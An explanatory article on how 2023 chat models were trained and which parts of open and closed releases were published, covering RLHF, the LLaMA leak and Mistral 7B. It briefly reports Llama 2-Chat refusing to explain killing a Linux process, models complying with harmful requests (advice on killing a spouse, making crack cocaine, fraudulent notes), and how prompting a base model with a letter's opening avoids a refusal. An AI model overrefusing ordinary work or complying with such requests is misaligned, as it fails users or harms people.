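# Open and closed language models in 2023: base, instruction-tuned and RLHF-tuned releases, and what openness meant for safety

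## How a chat model is made, and what can be released

A chat model such as ChatGPT is a large language model that its developer has trained, in several steps, to answer requests. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

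In 2023, developers differed widely in how much of this they published. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and offered the model only over the internet. Meta released Llama 2's weights for download, but not the code that tuned it into a chat model. A few smaller projects also published their tuning data. These choices affected safety because the steps that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests come late in training, and each produces its own files, which a developer can release or withhold.

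### From base model to chat model

In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about LLaMA, an earlier Meta model whose weights had leaked. They wrote that when asked for a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money", ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. They concluded that Meta had done little to restrict its model. This is fair but incomplete, because they were also comparing two stages of training. LLaMA was a base model and ChatGPT a finished chat model, so the result would probably have been much the same if Meta had offered LLaMA only through a website.

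A base model has had only pretraining, so it has learned to continue text the way its training text, mostly from the web, tends to continue. A milder version of the request, "write a note asking my parents for money", might come from a page of writing exercises, in which case the most likely next line is another exercise. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave OpenAI's base model GPT-3 a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts. They chose the request to illustrate this behavior, but did not hand-pick the output. Fortune (2022) described the same behavior in response to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old.

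The model can still write the note. Someone who types "Dear Mum and Dad, I hate to ask, but" will probably get the rest of a letter. A fraudster can do the same, because nobody has yet trained the model to refuse anything.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write sample requests with good answers, and the developer continues training the model to predict the next token on these examples. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with answers from a team of about 40 contractors. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used 27,540 examples and counted only the errors on the answer's tokens, so that the model learned to write answers and not requests. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which writes a note to the parents when asked for one.

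A tuned model learns to refuse from its training examples, so its response to the fraudulent version of the request depends on them. In one of Meta's examples, the annotator declines to write a brutal, sweary insult and offers constructive feedback instead. Training on examples like this, which deal with harmful requests, is called safety training. For OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT, labellers put helpfulness first during training, and Ouyang and colleagues reported that the model usually followed an instruction even where that could do harm. When told to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3, its base model. A tuned model can therefore be more dangerous than its base model when someone uses it to make harmful requests.

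Writing example answers is slow, and each one shows only one way to respond. Comparing answers is quicker. The model produces several notes to the parents, perhaps a blunt one and one that explains what the money is for and offers to pay it back, and a labeller picks the best. For the fraudulent request, the labeller may have to choose between a convincing note and a refusal, and the developer's written guidelines largely determine that choice. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, across 33,000 prompts.

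The developer trains a reward model on these records, which are called preference data. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes a request and an answer and outputs a single score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's, and the gap between the two represents the odds that a person would prefer the first. The measure is noisy. Labellers at OpenAI agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on about 70% of the time.

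### The RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to tune the chat model. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers likelier. No human needs to judge these new answers. SFT nudges the model token by token towards an answer that someone has already written; RLHF, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, works on whole answers and also teaches the model which ones to avoid. The training looks for the model π that does best on this quantity:

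maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

- x is a prompt from the training set, such as the request for a note.
- π is the model in training. For each prompt x it gives every possible answer y a probability, π(y | x).
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.
- E[ ] is the average over many prompts, and over the answers that π itself produces for them.
- π₀ is the starting model, normally a frozen copy of the one that came out of SFT.
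- KL( π ‖ π₀ ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over π's own answers, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ). It is zero when the two models agree and large when π favours answers that π₀ would hardly ever give.
- β sets the price of moving away. Touvron and colleagues used 0.01 for their two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

Without the second term, the model would drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. Touvron and colleagues kept the penalty partly to avoid answers that score well with the reward model but badly with people. Ouyang and colleagues added a further term for ordinary text prediction because RLHF had lowered the model's results on several public benchmarks.

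The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. Dividing by −β turns the problem into one of making π as close as possible to a reweighted copy of the starting model, in which each answer has the probability π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ), rescaled so that the total is one. Some invented numbers show what that means. Suppose that after SFT the model writes the fraudulent note 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, and that the reward model scores the refusal two points higher. At β = 1 the refusals rise to about 65%, and at β = 0.5 to about 93%. No positive β brings the note's share to exactly zero. Real training only approximates this solution, but the solution does suggest that RLHF moves probability between answers the model could already give, and leaves the unwanted ones in there with less of it. (Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, aims at the same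 solution without a separate reward model.)

All this tuning took far less computation than pretraining. According to Ouyang and colleagues, training the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while SFT took 4.9 more and RLHF 60. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) describes the process as one that "unlocks" abilities the base model already had. Tuning still had a large effect on users, and labellers preferred the tuned model's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. A developer that publishes base weights has therefore released the product of nearly all the computation that goes into a chat model. Human judgement was harder for outsiders to obtain, and Lambert puts the data budgets that open groups could not afford at $100,000 to $1 million.

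Tuning has since come to take a larger share of the computation. Lambert describes newer recipes with many more rounds of tuning, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that tuning accounted for about 5% of the total computation for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, and says the share is still growing across the field.

### The parts a developer can publish

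Each stage leaves something behind, and outsiders can do different things with each part.

| Part | Stage | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Pretraining | Search it for private, copyrighted or dangerous material, and check whether it contains the questions of a benchmark |
| Base weights | Pretraining | Tune the model on other data, with different safety training or none |
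| SFT data | Supervised fine-tuning | Read which requests the examples answer and which they refuse, and train another model on them |
| Preference data | Human comparisons | See which answers won, look for bias among the labellers, and train a new reward model |
| Reward model | Human comparisons | Score any answer, and hunt for bad answers that score well |
| Intermediate checkpoints (weights saved along the way) | Between stages | Compare the model before and after a stage to find what that stage changed |
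| Final weights | RLHF | Run the chat model privately, study its internals, and train it further, refusals included |
| Code | All stages | Repeat the training, given data and hardware, and find settings that a paper leaves out |

The parts are more useful together. A researcher who has only the final weights can find that the model refuses the fraudulent note, but can't tell whether the refusal came from an SFT example or from the reward model. Having the SFT checkpoint, the reward model and the code as well would let the researcher rerun the RLHF stage with a different β and see how the refusals change.

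According to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), developers may withhold data and documentation because of intellectual property, consent and privacy, and may withhold the code and settings that would let others copy a model because of competition and misuse. Withholding preference data is awkward because it is also the best record of whose judgement a model reflects. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish OpenAI's preference data, but they did report that its labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, following instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. *The RLHF battle lines are drawn*, an Interconnects essay from early 2023, made the broader complaint that the values a company builds into an unreleased model are much harder to trace.

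### Open weights, open source and API access

A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, even if the developer withholds everything else. It is open source only if the developer releases the weights, the code and enough information about the data, all under a licence that allows any use. Llama 2 has open weights but is not open source. According to *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024), its developers published the architecture and weights but neither the reward model nor the RLHF code.

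People often confused the two terms in 2023. Blumenthal and Hawley called LLaMA an open source model, although Meta had meant it only for approved researchers. Licences also vary. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* scores them out of five, with one point each for permission to do research, use the licensed part commercially, modify it, copyright the modified version and release that version under another licence.

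A closed model stays on the developer's servers. Users reach it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests and receive answers. The developer can then watch for abuse, limit how many requests a customer sends, cut off a customer's access or change the model at any time. Outsiders normally see only the model's inputs and outputs, though some APIs also let customers fine-tune it.

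This control can harm research. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, recall that OpenAI withdrew API access to Codex, its code-writing model, on three days' notice, which undercut the reproducibility of at least 100 papers. A developer can't withdraw weights that others have downloaded, which protects research that relies on them but also prevents a recall if the developer learns of a dangerous flaw.

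Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, argued that the choice is wider than open or closed and set out six levels of access:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher is an example.
- Staged release: the developer publishes in steps and studies the risks in between, as OpenAI did in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
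- Hosted access: people use the model through an interface on the developer's servers, such as the ChatGPT website.
- API access: programs can query the model, as with GPT-3.
- Downloadable: the weights are available, but other parts, often the training data, are not.
- Fully open: every part is public, as with BLOOM, a multilingual model from a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers.

As a release becomes more open, outside audits get easier and misuse gets harder to control. At several of these levels, a developer can gate access by approving users one at a time, but Solaiman judged gating unreliable for downloads because approved users can pass the files on. Staged release can fail in a similar way. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its makers first offered it as a hosted service.

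The gradient works best for a system that has one set of weights, and Solaiman's survey of release trends leaves out models tuned with RLHF. A chat model's release has to be described separately for each training stage, because two releases can both count as downloadable and still reveal different things. If a developer publishes only the base weights, outsiders can tune the model as they like, but they learn nothing about how the developer trained its own product to refuse requests. If it publishes only the finished chat weights, outsiders can probe the refusals, but without the base model for comparison they will struggle to tell which behaviors came from tuning and which from the pretraining text.

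Surveys that graded each part of a release separately found that the data used for fine-tuning and RLHF was often withheld. In June 2023, Liesenfeld and colleagues assessed 15 chat projects on 13 features, with separate marks for the base model's data and weights and for the RLHF data and weights. Most projects shared source code, but at most half shared their RLHF data. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* covers 40 language models from 2019 to 2023. Weights and the code that runs a model were open roughly as often as closed, while fine-tuning data, alignment data and safety-testing materials were mostly closed. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) later offered a general scheme for classifying models by both the completeness and the openness of their release.

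Checking each stage separately also reveals problems that one project inherits from another. Many of the chat projects that Liesenfeld and colleagues examined were built on base models with undocumented training data, so they could be only partly open, whatever they released themselves. The Falcon models were advertised as ready for commercial use but included tuning data from Baize, whose terms forbade commercial use. Some releases now cover every stage. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes Olmo 3, a recent model family from the Allen Institute for AI, as having public base models and a documented sequence of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on top of them.

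## Which models had open weights in 2023

By the end of 2023, about ten developers had put capable base models online for anyone to download. Chat models with open weights were also common, but many were trained only on example answers or GPT-4's judgements. The few developers that paid people to compare answers mostly did not release the comparisons. The strongest chat models of the year had no public weights. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March, Anthropic launched Claude in March and Claude 2 in July, and Google switched its Bard chatbot to PaLM 2 in May. None of the three companies disclosed even how many parameters (individual weights) these models had.

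### Base models

Open base models existed before ChatGPT. The research group EleutherAI published GPT-Neo in March 2021. According to *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), GPT-Neo's largest version had 2.7 billion parameters, and open models of 6 and 20 billion followed. Meta matched GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, with OPT in May 2022. In 2023, releases came faster and more licences allowed commercial use, but most developers disclosed less about their training text.

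| Base model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Licence | Weights | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Meta | May 2022 | 125M–175B | Non-commercial | Public up to 66B, 175B on request | Sources named |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 560M–176B | RAIL, which bans listed uses | Public | Documented, partly available |
| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | 7B–65B | Non-commercial | Approved researchers only, then leaked | Sources and shares named |
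| Pythia | EleutherAI | April 2023 | 70M–12B | Apache 2.0 | Public | Public |
| MPT | MosaicML | May–June 2023 | 7B, 30B | Apache 2.0 | Public | Sources named |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | May–September 2023 | 7B, 40B, 180B | Apache 2.0 (own licence for 180B) | Public | Partly public |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Meta's own | After accepting the licence | Undisclosed |
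| Qwen | Alibaba | August–November 2023 | 1.8B–72B | Alibaba's own | Public | Undisclosed |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | September 2023 | 7B | Apache 2.0 | Public | Undisclosed |
| Yi | 01.AI | November 2023 | 6B, 34B | 01.AI's own | Public | Undisclosed |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | December 2023 | 47B, of which 13B work on any one token | Apache 2.0 | Public | Undisclosed |

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) considered the cost of running a model, which earlier work on training budgets had ignored. For a fixed training budget, a fairly large model trained on a moderate amount of text performs best. But a developer pays for training once and for running the model every day, so a smaller model trained for longer can be cheaper overall. They trained their 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3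 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size, and it ran on a single graphics processor. The 65-billion-parameter model was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind, which no earlier open model had been.

LLaMA's smaller size made it cheap to run, both for Meta and for everyone else. Few people could have run the 175-billion-parameter OPT model even if they had its weights. Many more could run a model that fits on one processor, and most of the open models that followed came in a size of around 7 billion parameters.

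Meta disclosed less about Llama 2's training data than about LLaMA's. Touvron and colleagues broke down LLaMA's training text by source: 67% from Common Crawl (an archive of the web), 15% from a cleaned version of the same archive, 4.5% each from code, Wikipedia and books, and the rest from scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Five months later, Meta described Llama 2's data only as a new mix from public sources. Competition probably explains some of this change. Being specific also carried a legal risk. When the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other writers sued Meta in July 2023, their complaint relied on the LLaMA paper's mention of Books3, a collection of pirated books.

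Pythia's training data is public, so outsiders can study how it shaped the models. EleutherAI trained models of many sizes on the same text in the same order, and published 154 checkpoints of each. Researchers can therefore look up what a model had seen by a given point in training, and check whether a larger model reacted differently to the same passage. *Pythia* (2023) used the models to study how they memorise text, how the frequency of a term in the data affects performance, and whether changing the gendered words in late training data reduces bias. Outsiders can't run these experiments on Mistral 7B, a far better model, because they don't know what it was trained on.

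The licences' differences had little to do with how easily people could get the files. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source software licence and permits any use, including sale. Llama 2's licence allowed most commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission, and no one could use the model's output to improve a rival language model. BLOOM's developers published more than almost anyone, but their Responsible AI License (RAIL) forbids a list of uses, so BLOOM isn't open source in the strict sense. Pythia is the only entry that clearly meets that standard. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture to Harvard students, uses a looser test of public weights, data and code, but its list of key models for research still has only two fully open ones from before 2024, BLOOM and Pythia.

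### Instruction-tuned models

Tuning took so little computation that the main difficulty was getting a set of good example answers. The groups below got theirs from different sources.

| Instruction-tuned model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Licence | Weights | Tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | BigScience | November 2022 | 560M–176B | RAIL | Public | Public: existing language tasks rewritten as instructions |
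| Alpaca | Stanford University | March 2023 | 7B | Non-commercial | As changes to LLaMA's weights | Public: 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model |
| Vicuna | LMSYS, a university group | March 2023 | 7B, 13B | Non-commercial | As changes to LLaMA's weights | Withheld: conversations that users had shared with ChatGPT |
| Dolly 2.0 | Databricks | April 2023 | 3B–12B | MIT, a permissive licence | Public | Public: 15,000 examples by employees |
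| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral AI | September 2023 | 7B | Apache 2.0 | Public | Unnamed public datasets |

Many small teams had a closed model write their tuning examples. Liesenfeld and colleagues describe this as "parasitizing on the human labour" in the source model, since people had written and ranked the answers that taught ChatGPT to respond well. In an extreme case, Baize's makers took questions from online forums and had ChatGPT play both sides of the conversation. On Opening Up ChatGPT, the website that continued Liesenfeld and colleagues' survey, more than a dozen entries are labelled "synthetic" for some or all of the tuning data.

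This shortcut also made it harder to tell whose choices a model reflects. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers picks up some of OpenAI's decisions about what to refuse, but its developers don't get OpenAI's guidelines or any record of why its labellers preferred those answers. Publishing the 52,000 Alpaca examples lets outsiders read what the model learned from, but OpenAI still holds the human judgements behind them. Databricks avoided this problem with Dolly by having its own staff write the examples and using Pythia as the base. Outsiders could therefore trace the chat model back to its pretraining text, though it was weak even by the standards of April 2023.

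### Mistral 7B Instruct and moderation

Mistral AI was a five-month-old Paris company when it released Mistral 7B on 27 September 2023. Two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked on LLaMA at Meta. The company first posted the weights as a torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers, so there was no central copy to take down. It published Mistral 7B Instruct, a version tuned on public instruction datasets, alongside the base model.

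Paul Röttger, a researcher who tests language models for safety, tried the model for about twenty minutes and wrote that he was shocked by how readily it followed malicious instructions. The technology site 404 Media reported his findings two days after the release. The model had given advice on killing a spouse and on making crack cocaine, and the site stressed that nobody could now withdraw it. Meta had made safety a central aim for Llama 2. Röttger, who favoured open models, objected mainly that a well-funded company had presented its model as a rival to Llama 2 without mentioning that it had done no comparable safety work.

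Mistral's model card describes the Instruct version of Mistral 7B as a quick demonstration that the base model is easy to tune. It states that the model has no moderation mechanism and invites the community to help work out guardrails. In the company's paper on the model, published in October 2023, Jiang and colleagues presented a system prompt (standing instructions that go in front of every conversation) that tells the model to avoid harmful or unethical content. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 of the harmful requests they tried. They also gave an example of a drawback of heavier safety training. When asked how to kill a process on a Linux computer, Llama 2-Chat refused, while Mistral's model explained the command.

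The system prompt is a reasonable tool for a company that wants to keep a customer-service bot's answers appropriate. It doesn't stop someone who downloads the weights to get harmful answers, because that person can leave the prompt out. So the 175 refusals address a different concern from Röttger's. Mistral could fairly say that the base model was the larger release, that it had no safety training either, and that anyone could have tuned it on the same public datasets in an afternoon or so. That argument supports publishing the chat version, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a one-sentence warning.

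Mistral took the same approach in December, when it announced Mixtral and told developers that, without a suitable prompt, the model would follow any instructions it received. By then Mistral had added preference tuning to its training. Preference tuning teaches a model to give the kinds of responses that are rewarded in comparisons with others, so the model will seldom refuse requests if its developer doesn't reward refusals.

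### Preference-tuned models

Nine open-weight chat models received some form of preference tuning in 2023 and either became well known or were announced as the first of their kind. Anyone could download all nine, but the two built on LLaMA came as files that worked only when combined with Meta's original weights.

| Preference-tuned model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Licence | SFT data public? | Preference data public? | Who judged, and how the model learned |
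|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | March 2023 | 6B | Own | No | No | RLHF, by the developers' account |
| StableVicuna | Stability AI | April 2023 | 13B | Non-commercial | Yes | Yes | People; reinforcement learning |
| OpenAssistant (RLHF version) | LAION | Spring 2023 | 30B | LLaMA's terms | Yes | Yes | Volunteers; reinforcement learning |
| Llama 2-Chat | Meta | July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Meta's own | No | No | Paid annotators; reinforcement learning |
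| Baichuan 2-Chat | Baichuan | September 2023 | 7B, 13B | Own | No | No | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
| Zephyr | Hugging Face | October 2023 | 7B | MIT | Yes | Yes | GPT-4; direct preference optimisation (DPO) |
| Tülu 2 DPO | Allen Institute for AI | November 2023 | 7B–70B | Own, with use restrictions | Yes | Yes | GPT-4; DPO |
| Starling | University of California, Berkeley | November 2023 | 7B | Non-commercial | Started from another group's chat model | Yes | GPT-4; reinforcement learning |
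| Mixtral Instruct | Mistral AI | December 2023 | 47B | Apache 2.0 | No | No | Undisclosed; DPO |

ChatGLM-6B was the earliest open-weight chatbot reported to be trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but StableVicuna was probably the first whose training outsiders could check. ChatGLM-6B's developers released it on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4, and listed RLHF among its training steps. They published neither the comparisons nor an account of the reward model, so outsiders cannot verify the claim. When StableVicuna came out six weeks later, Stability AI called it the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. It was not open source, because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, but its makers named the datasets behind both the tuning and the reward model.

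Both claims are about chat models. OpenAI had published a preference-tuned model for summarising text in 2020, along with the reward model and the human comparisons. Anthropic published a large set of its crowdworkers' comparisons in 2022. StableVicuna's developers used that set to train their reward model, so Anthropic supplied some of the training data for an early open RLHF model, although it never released Claude's weights.

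Fewer models count as RLHF-tuned if the term requires both human comparisons and reinforcement learning. Llama 2-Chat, StableVicuna and OpenAssistant meet both requirements. Baichuan's technical report describes the same steps, and ChatGLM-6B may have followed them. Zephyr and Tülu 2 were trained without reinforcement learning, on comparisons made by GPT-4. Starling's developers trained and released a reward model and ran reinforcement learning against it, but its comparisons also came from GPT-4. Mistral AI did not say who or what produced the paired answers for Mixtral.

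Researchers who wanted to study human preference data alongside a model trained on it could use StableVicuna or OpenAssistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) presents its dataset, whose messages volunteers wrote and ranked, as an effort to "democratize research on aligning large language models". Neither StableVicuna nor OpenAssistant was close to Llama 2-Chat in quality. Researchers had no access to the human preference data used to train the strongest open chat models, and the later open datasets mostly contain GPT-4's ratings.

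### The 2023 openness survey and its successor

The June 2023 survey by Liesenfeld and colleagues is the most systematic record of what these projects released. It compared 15 chat projects, all of which had appeared within about six months, on 13 features ranging from source code to peer-reviewed papers and APIs. Two projects ranked highest: BigScience's family built on BLOOMZ and a related model called mT0, and OpenAssistant. Most of the rest were small projects that added some code to someone else's base model. Several were little more than wrappers around a closed model. None had a peer-reviewed paper.

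Liesenfeld and colleagues found that at best half of the projects shared their RLHF data, but they used the term "RLHF" loosely. Their stated criterion for including a project was a language model with RLHF, yet BLOOMZ, one of the two leaders, had only supervised fine-tuning, as did Alpaca and Dolly, which appear on the later website. According to a note on Opening Up ChatGPT, "RL" there may mean any tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. The finding therefore means that about half of the projects, at most, published tuning data of any kind. The share that published human comparisons must have been much lower, since most projects had never collected any.

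Another limit is that the scoring weights every feature equally. On the website, an open feature earns one point, a partly open one half a point and a closed one nothing, and models are ranked by their total. A packaged download therefore counts as much as the preference data. That is sensible for choosing a model to teach with, but less so for finding out why a model refuses a request.

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) turned the project into the European Open Source AI Index, which also covers models for images, audio and video. It still ranks models by openness and scores the base model and the tuned model separately. As of August 2026, the index has more than 120 entries, led by YuLan, from Renmin University in Beijing, and the Swiss model Apertus. BLOOMZ is third and OpenAssistant ninth. Both date from the first months of the chatbot boom and remain more open than nearly every model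 released since. Llama 2 is outside the top hundred, and Qwen and Baichuan rank lower still.

According to its entry in the index, Llama 2 ranks low because users must request access and accept Meta's licence before downloading either the base or the chat weights, and because Meta withheld the training code and its own RLHF data. Meta had also used some open preference datasets in training. It did publish more than most developers about RLHF and safety measures, which its paper covers in "quite some detail", according to the entry.

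StableVicuna ranks next to Llama 2 in the index, but its developers used public human comparisons, while Meta withheld its own. For studying how a model learned to refuse, this is the most important difference between the two. The difference is not visible in the total scores because StableVicuna loses points elsewhere, partly for what it inherited from LLaMA. The index is a good guide to whether a model labelled "open source" is actually open, but for safety research the separate scores are more useful than the rank.

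### What open-weight developers publish in late 2026

Nearly all the leading open-weight developers of late 2026 publish a finished, tuned model, but they differ in what else they release. DeepSeek also lists base checkpoints for its V4 models, which let outsiders compare the models before and after tuning. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with a technical report and some of its infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. In November it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put 93 days behind the closed frontier. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) notes that NVIDIA publishes most of its data and that Xiaomi has released some of its reinforcement-learning environments, which it calls rare at this scale. These environments are tasks with automatic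 checks, and they now serve much of the purpose of preference data. Meta gave its Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people would run it without Meta's own guardrails, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). This is nearly the opposite of Mistral's choice in 2023. Complete releases still come mainly from smaller or publicly funded projects, such as *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which includes base and tuned models, web pretraining data and instruction data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

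## LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna: a leaked base model tuned by outsiders

On 24 February 2023 Meta published a paper and code for LLaMA, a model in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, but it meant to share the weights only with researchers it approved. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would consider applications case by case from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and would release the weights under a noncommercial licence. Meta gave safety as a reason both for sharing the model and for restricting it. It said that outside researchers needed access to large models to work on bias, toxicity and misinformation, and that the limits would "prevent misuse".

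People at Meta disagreed about how open to be. The New York Times (2023) reported that the legal and policy teams had resisted the open release of an AI bot built by the company's Paris researchers, and had reminded Mark Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Meta's platforms. By contrast, Guillaume Lample, one of LLaMA's developers, announced on Twitter that the weights were "open and available". Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) reproduced his post under a headline about applying for access. Case-by-case approval may have been a compromise between the two sides.

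### The leak

The compromise lasted a week, until someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The Decoder noted that applicants had commented on Reddit that Meta gave out access without asking much, so the approval process may not have filtered out many people even before the leak. One user asked Meta to add the torrent link to the company's page on GitHub, the code-hosting site, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

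Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice, for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by its release strategy. It also told Fortune (2023) and other outlets that it would continue open research. Meanwhile, its lawyers sent copyright notices. GitHub applied one, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), to an entire network of 403 repositories because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed as much as the original.

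The notices came too late to have much effect. Volunteers had already written software to run LLaMA on ordinary computers. Willison recorded in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that by 13 March one of them had it running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A day later someone had it running on an older Pixel phone at one second per token.

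Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. He had a point, because the licence still bound universities and companies, which had reputations to protect and lawyers to consult, but did not stop anyone willing to download the model by torrent.

### Why LLaMA had no refusals to remove

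CyberScoop also suggested that getting LLaMA to explain explosives or write malware was "merely a question of fine-tuning". This gets the position of a base model slightly wrong. Fine-tuning would make the model more convenient to use, but nobody needed it to get past the model's safety training, because there wasn't any. LLaMA's safeguards were the application form and the licence, and both stayed behind when the weights leaked. (Meta's next chat model, Llama 2-Chat, was different in this respect.)

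Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* warned that the model "has not been trained with human feedback" and could therefore produce toxic or false text. It also warned against building products on the model without first assessing the risks. The only mitigation it listed was a filter that favoured web pages resembling Wikipedia and its references. Such a filter improves the average quality of the text but would not remove a well-written page about explosives.

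A base model can still produce a refusal. Its training text includes many examples of people declining requests, so if a prompt looks like the start of a conversation with a polite assistant, "sorry, I can't help with that" is a plausible next line. But a user who wants a fraudulent letter can avoid the refusal by writing the letter's opening for the model to continue, instead of asking for the letter.

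One of Meta's own tests shows how loosely a base model like LLaMA follows instructions. Touvron and colleagues had LLaMA complete about 100,000 prompts from a benchmark called RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic tool scored the results from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). They then repeated the test with an instruction to complete the sentence in a polite, respectful and unbiased manner. With the instruction, the smallest model's average score fell from 0.106 to 0.081, but the largest model's rose from 0.128 to 0.141. The researchers also tested for stereotypes and truthfulness, and acknowledged that these tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

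### The senators' letter

Hawley and Blumenthal sent their letter on 6 June 2023, three months after the leak. The note from the son in trouble was one example in a broader case, given in full in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators argued that Meta should have known the weights would spread, given how little it did to protect them, and that it had apparently not meaningfully assessed the consequences. They also argued that a company can update and control a centralised model to stop abuse, while an open one "will always be available to bad actors".

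Their complaint about the missing risk assessment mostly holds up. Meta's lawyers and policy staff had evidently argued about open release, but neither the paper nor the model card discusses what might follow if the weights got out. The evidence of harm was thinner. The senators cited pornographic deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion, which is an image generator, and reported that someone had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. They also said that people had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and fraud. (Better evidence on misuse came later.)

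The letter is more favourable to openness than its reputation suggests. Hawley and Blumenthal accepted that open access lets a larger community find and fix vulnerabilities, and that having the full model allows research that is harder on closed systems such as GPT-4. They worried that centralised AI would stifle competition and entrench the large technology firms. They qualified their preference for centralised control with the words "at least at this stage".

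They put nine questions to Zuckerberg and gave him until 15 June to answer. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done in training to prevent abuse, and whether it had a policy for withholding models above a certain size or capability. In the fifth question, probably the most useful, they asked whether Meta had considered offering researchers an API or a limited sandbox on its own machines, and when it thought full access was necessary.

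An API would have been enough for some of the research Meta said it wanted, such as measuring toxicity or bias, which can be done by sending in prompts and scoring the answers. But it would not have let researchers look inside the model or retrain it unless Meta had built a service for that. A sandbox with its own processors could have supported both, but Meta would have paid for the computing and decided whose experiments to run.

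### Replies from defenders of open release

VentureBeat collected several replies, including one from Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but did not consider the release "an unacceptable risk". He said LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and not dramatically bigger than earlier open ones such as EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Manning thought regulating a technology's uses was often better than regulating its availability. He also pointed out that a laboratory in the United Arab Emirates had since released Falcon, a better model, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference.

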